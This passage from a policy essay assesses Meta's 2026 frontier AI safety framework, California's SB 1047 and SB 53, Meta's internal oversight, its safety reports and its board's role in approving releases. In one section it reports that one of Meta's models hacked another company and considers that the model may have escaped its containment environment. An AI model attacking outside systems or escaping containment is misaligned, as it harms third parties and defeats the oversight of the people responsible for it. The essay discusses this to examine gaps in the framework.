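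The 2026 framework requires more of Meta, which must promptly update its safety report when changed circumstances materially alter its earlier assessment. A jump from moderate to high surely qualifies. However, another clause presumes that a model keeps its rating after "non-material" fine-tuning or the addition of tools. That clause probably concerns changes Meta makes itself. If it also covers tools that outsiders add, Meta could avoid a new rating by deciding that a tool was not material.

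Besides updating the report, Meta could stop offering the download, ask hosting sites to remove their copies, warn software companies and withhold the model's successor. These steps would be sensible, but the framework doesn't clearly require any of them for a model that is already public, and none would remove the copies on other people's machines.

SB 1047 would not have recalled the copies either, but it would have let the attorney general ask a court whether Meta had been careful when it published a model three points below its own cutoff. Knowing this, Meta might have left a bigger margin. SB 53 would require Meta to report a critical incident but not to withdraw the model.

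Meta could improve its framework without any new law by following Concordia AI and Z.AI's advice to use a lower cutoff for open weights, which could be, say, 60%. Meta does test open-weight models more rigorously, which has a similar effect for attacks it can anticipate but doesn't protect against tools nobody has thought of yet.

### Whether Meta can promise this and oppose the law

There is a reasonable case that Meta has been consistent. Meta argues that catastrophic outcomes change less than the abilities of AI models, so rules should start from the outcomes and let the tests change over time. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, also describes outcome-based thresholds as a useful way to link a model to the harm it might eventually do. A company that holds this view could adopt such rules for itself and still fear that legislators would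 write the wrong tests into law.

Meta's revisions to its own framework support the fear that legislation could lock in an outdated standard. Within fourteen months, Meta replaced its central test, redefined which models the framework covered and added a new category of risk. If a legislature had copied the "uniquely enable" test into law in 2025, that law might have held developers to a much weaker standard than the one Meta uses now.

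This argument is weak against the two bills that California's legislature passed. The final SB 1047 also started from outcomes and used the flexible standard of reasonable care, and SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. So flexibility can't explain why Meta opposed SB 1047. A better explanation is that Meta wanted to make the final decision itself, which is at least a consistent position, especially for a company that feared unlimited damages.

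The trouble with that position is that Meta can rewrite its own promise. In April 2026 it changed its response to critical risk from "stop" to something more permissive, and nobody outside the company could have prevented it. Most of the other changes were improvements, but Meta could equally have made the framework worse. Even the current text leaves a lot to Meta's judgment, such as what counts as an acceptable risk or a major incident.

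Meta's Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, rates the model and approves its release. Employees who think Meta has broken the framework can report it anonymously, but their reports go to these same two people and an internal governance team. Meta was still developing this procedure when it published the framework. An employee who thought the Chief AI Officer had ignored a danger would have good reason to want an outside authority, which California's laws provide.

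SB 53, which Meta didn't help to pass, has partly solved the enforcement problem. It requires large frontier developers to follow the plans they publish, so if Meta has trained a model above the compute threshold, California could fine it for breaking its own framework. But the fine would be small for Meta, which also remains free to weaken the framework before acting.

SB 53 may also have shaped the promise. Several of Meta's additions in 2026 resemble duties in that law, including the 10^26 threshold, the whistleblower protections and the risk summaries for authorities on models Meta uses internally. Meta doesn't attribute these to California, and other companies' frameworks may have influenced it too. But if the law did prompt these additions, regulation improved Meta's voluntary framework.

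### The safety reports and the hacking incident

Meta has kept its promise to publish safety reports, at least for Muse Spark, its main model of April 2026. It announced the report and the new framework together in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). According to a separate Meta post, the company tested the model before and after adding safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark refused 98% of requests on one benchmark related to biological weapons. That is a good result for a closed model, but it is little evidence of how safe an open one would be.

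This made the October release of Muse Spark Open, a version of the later Muse Spark 1.2, a harder decision. If 1.2 was as capable in chemistry and biology as the original Muse Spark, Meta needed evidence that its extra safety training would still work after an attacker retrained the model, or that the model's abilities were below the high level. Under the framework, a move from closed to open release calls for an updated report, which should include that evidence.

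In August, Chan and Ortutay reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company. According to their headline, this happened days before Zuckerberg's essay. Reuters also lists Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among companies whose models were involved in recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither article names the model or the victim or explains how the attack happened, so it is hard to judge how serious it was.

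The incident exposes a gap in the framework. To count as one of Meta's cyber outcomes, an attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so a break-in that did little damage would not qualify. If the model got out of the environment where Meta had placed it, the closest category is loss of containment, which Meta says needs more research before it can set thresholds. Yet an unplanned attack on a real company is the kind of early warning that a framework for catastrophic risk should take into account.

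Meta promises to update a model's safety report after a major incident, but it decides which incidents are major. In his essay, Zuckerberg mentioned the attack on Hugging Face but left out the one by Meta's own model, which would have been at least as relevant to readers deciding how much to trust Meta's judgment.

### The delayed agent and the federal reviews

The delay of Muse is better evidence in Meta's favour. ETV Bharat called the delayed product an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identified it as Meta's personal AI agent, which is separate from the Muse Spark model. An agent that acts on someone's behalf can do a lot of damage if an attacker takes it over, so several months of extra security work seem justified.

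But Zuckerberg did not say that the framework had required the delay or that Muse had reached one of its thresholds. Meta also had strong business reasons to wait, since customers would blame it if the agent leaked their messages or emptied their bank accounts. If an attacker used an open-weight model to cause a catastrophe, most of the victims may never have used a Meta product and may be unable to show which model the attacker used. A company can therefore be careful about harm to its customers and still take too many chances with catastrophic risks from open weights.

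Meta was slower than its rivals to accept outside review. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models to the voluntary federal programme that OpenAI, Google and others had joined. The quotation in the title suggests that the two sides were negotiating, so Meta was not necessarily refusing. Still, its delay in joining a voluntary programme weakens the idea that it objects only to compulsion. In September Zuckerberg praised independent evaluators and said that Meta already used them in several areas, but a company that hires its own evaluators can choose what they examine.

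### The independent directors

In August Zuckerberg offered a remedy for some of this. He wrote that having him or anyone else as the sole decision-maker on superintelligence was not in his interest, Meta's or the world's. Under the plan in Meta's essay, the independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Meta will need to revise its April framework, which gave the board only general oversight of products and compliance.

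This would be an improvement because it would make it harder for the Chief AI Officer to relax the criteria just before a launch, and would require him to justify his decisions to people who don't run the AI lab. It would also go further than SB 53, which doesn't require a company's directors to approve its safety plan.

But the directors may have less power than it sounds. Zuckerberg wrote that they would review releases, which doesn't clearly mean they could stop one. He also controls Meta through his shareholder votes, so directors who blocked an important model might soon lose their seats. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of the board to be independent under stock exchange rules, and the board judges who qualifies. Those rules mainly concern a director's ties to the company and don't cover whether the director knows anything about biological weapons or has a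 stake in the debate over AI regulation.

Marc Andreessen was on Meta's board in January 2025, when the company announced three new directors. His venture capital firm opposed SB 1047, and he later became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. If he is still a director and counts as independent, he could help decide when a Meta model is safe enough to publish. He might do this conscientiously, but few people who worry about open weights would choose him to make that decision.

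The board also has a risk and strategy committee, which could take on the work. Its stated job is to oversee the company's main strategic risks and opportunities (Meta, 2026), which will conflict with protecting the public when a dangerous model is also profitable. Zuckerberg has since signed the White House Accord, which adds an outside auditor. If that auditor can see the test results and publish its disagreements with the board, Meta will have voluntarily accepted much of what an audit law would require, though it could still legally dismiss the auditor.
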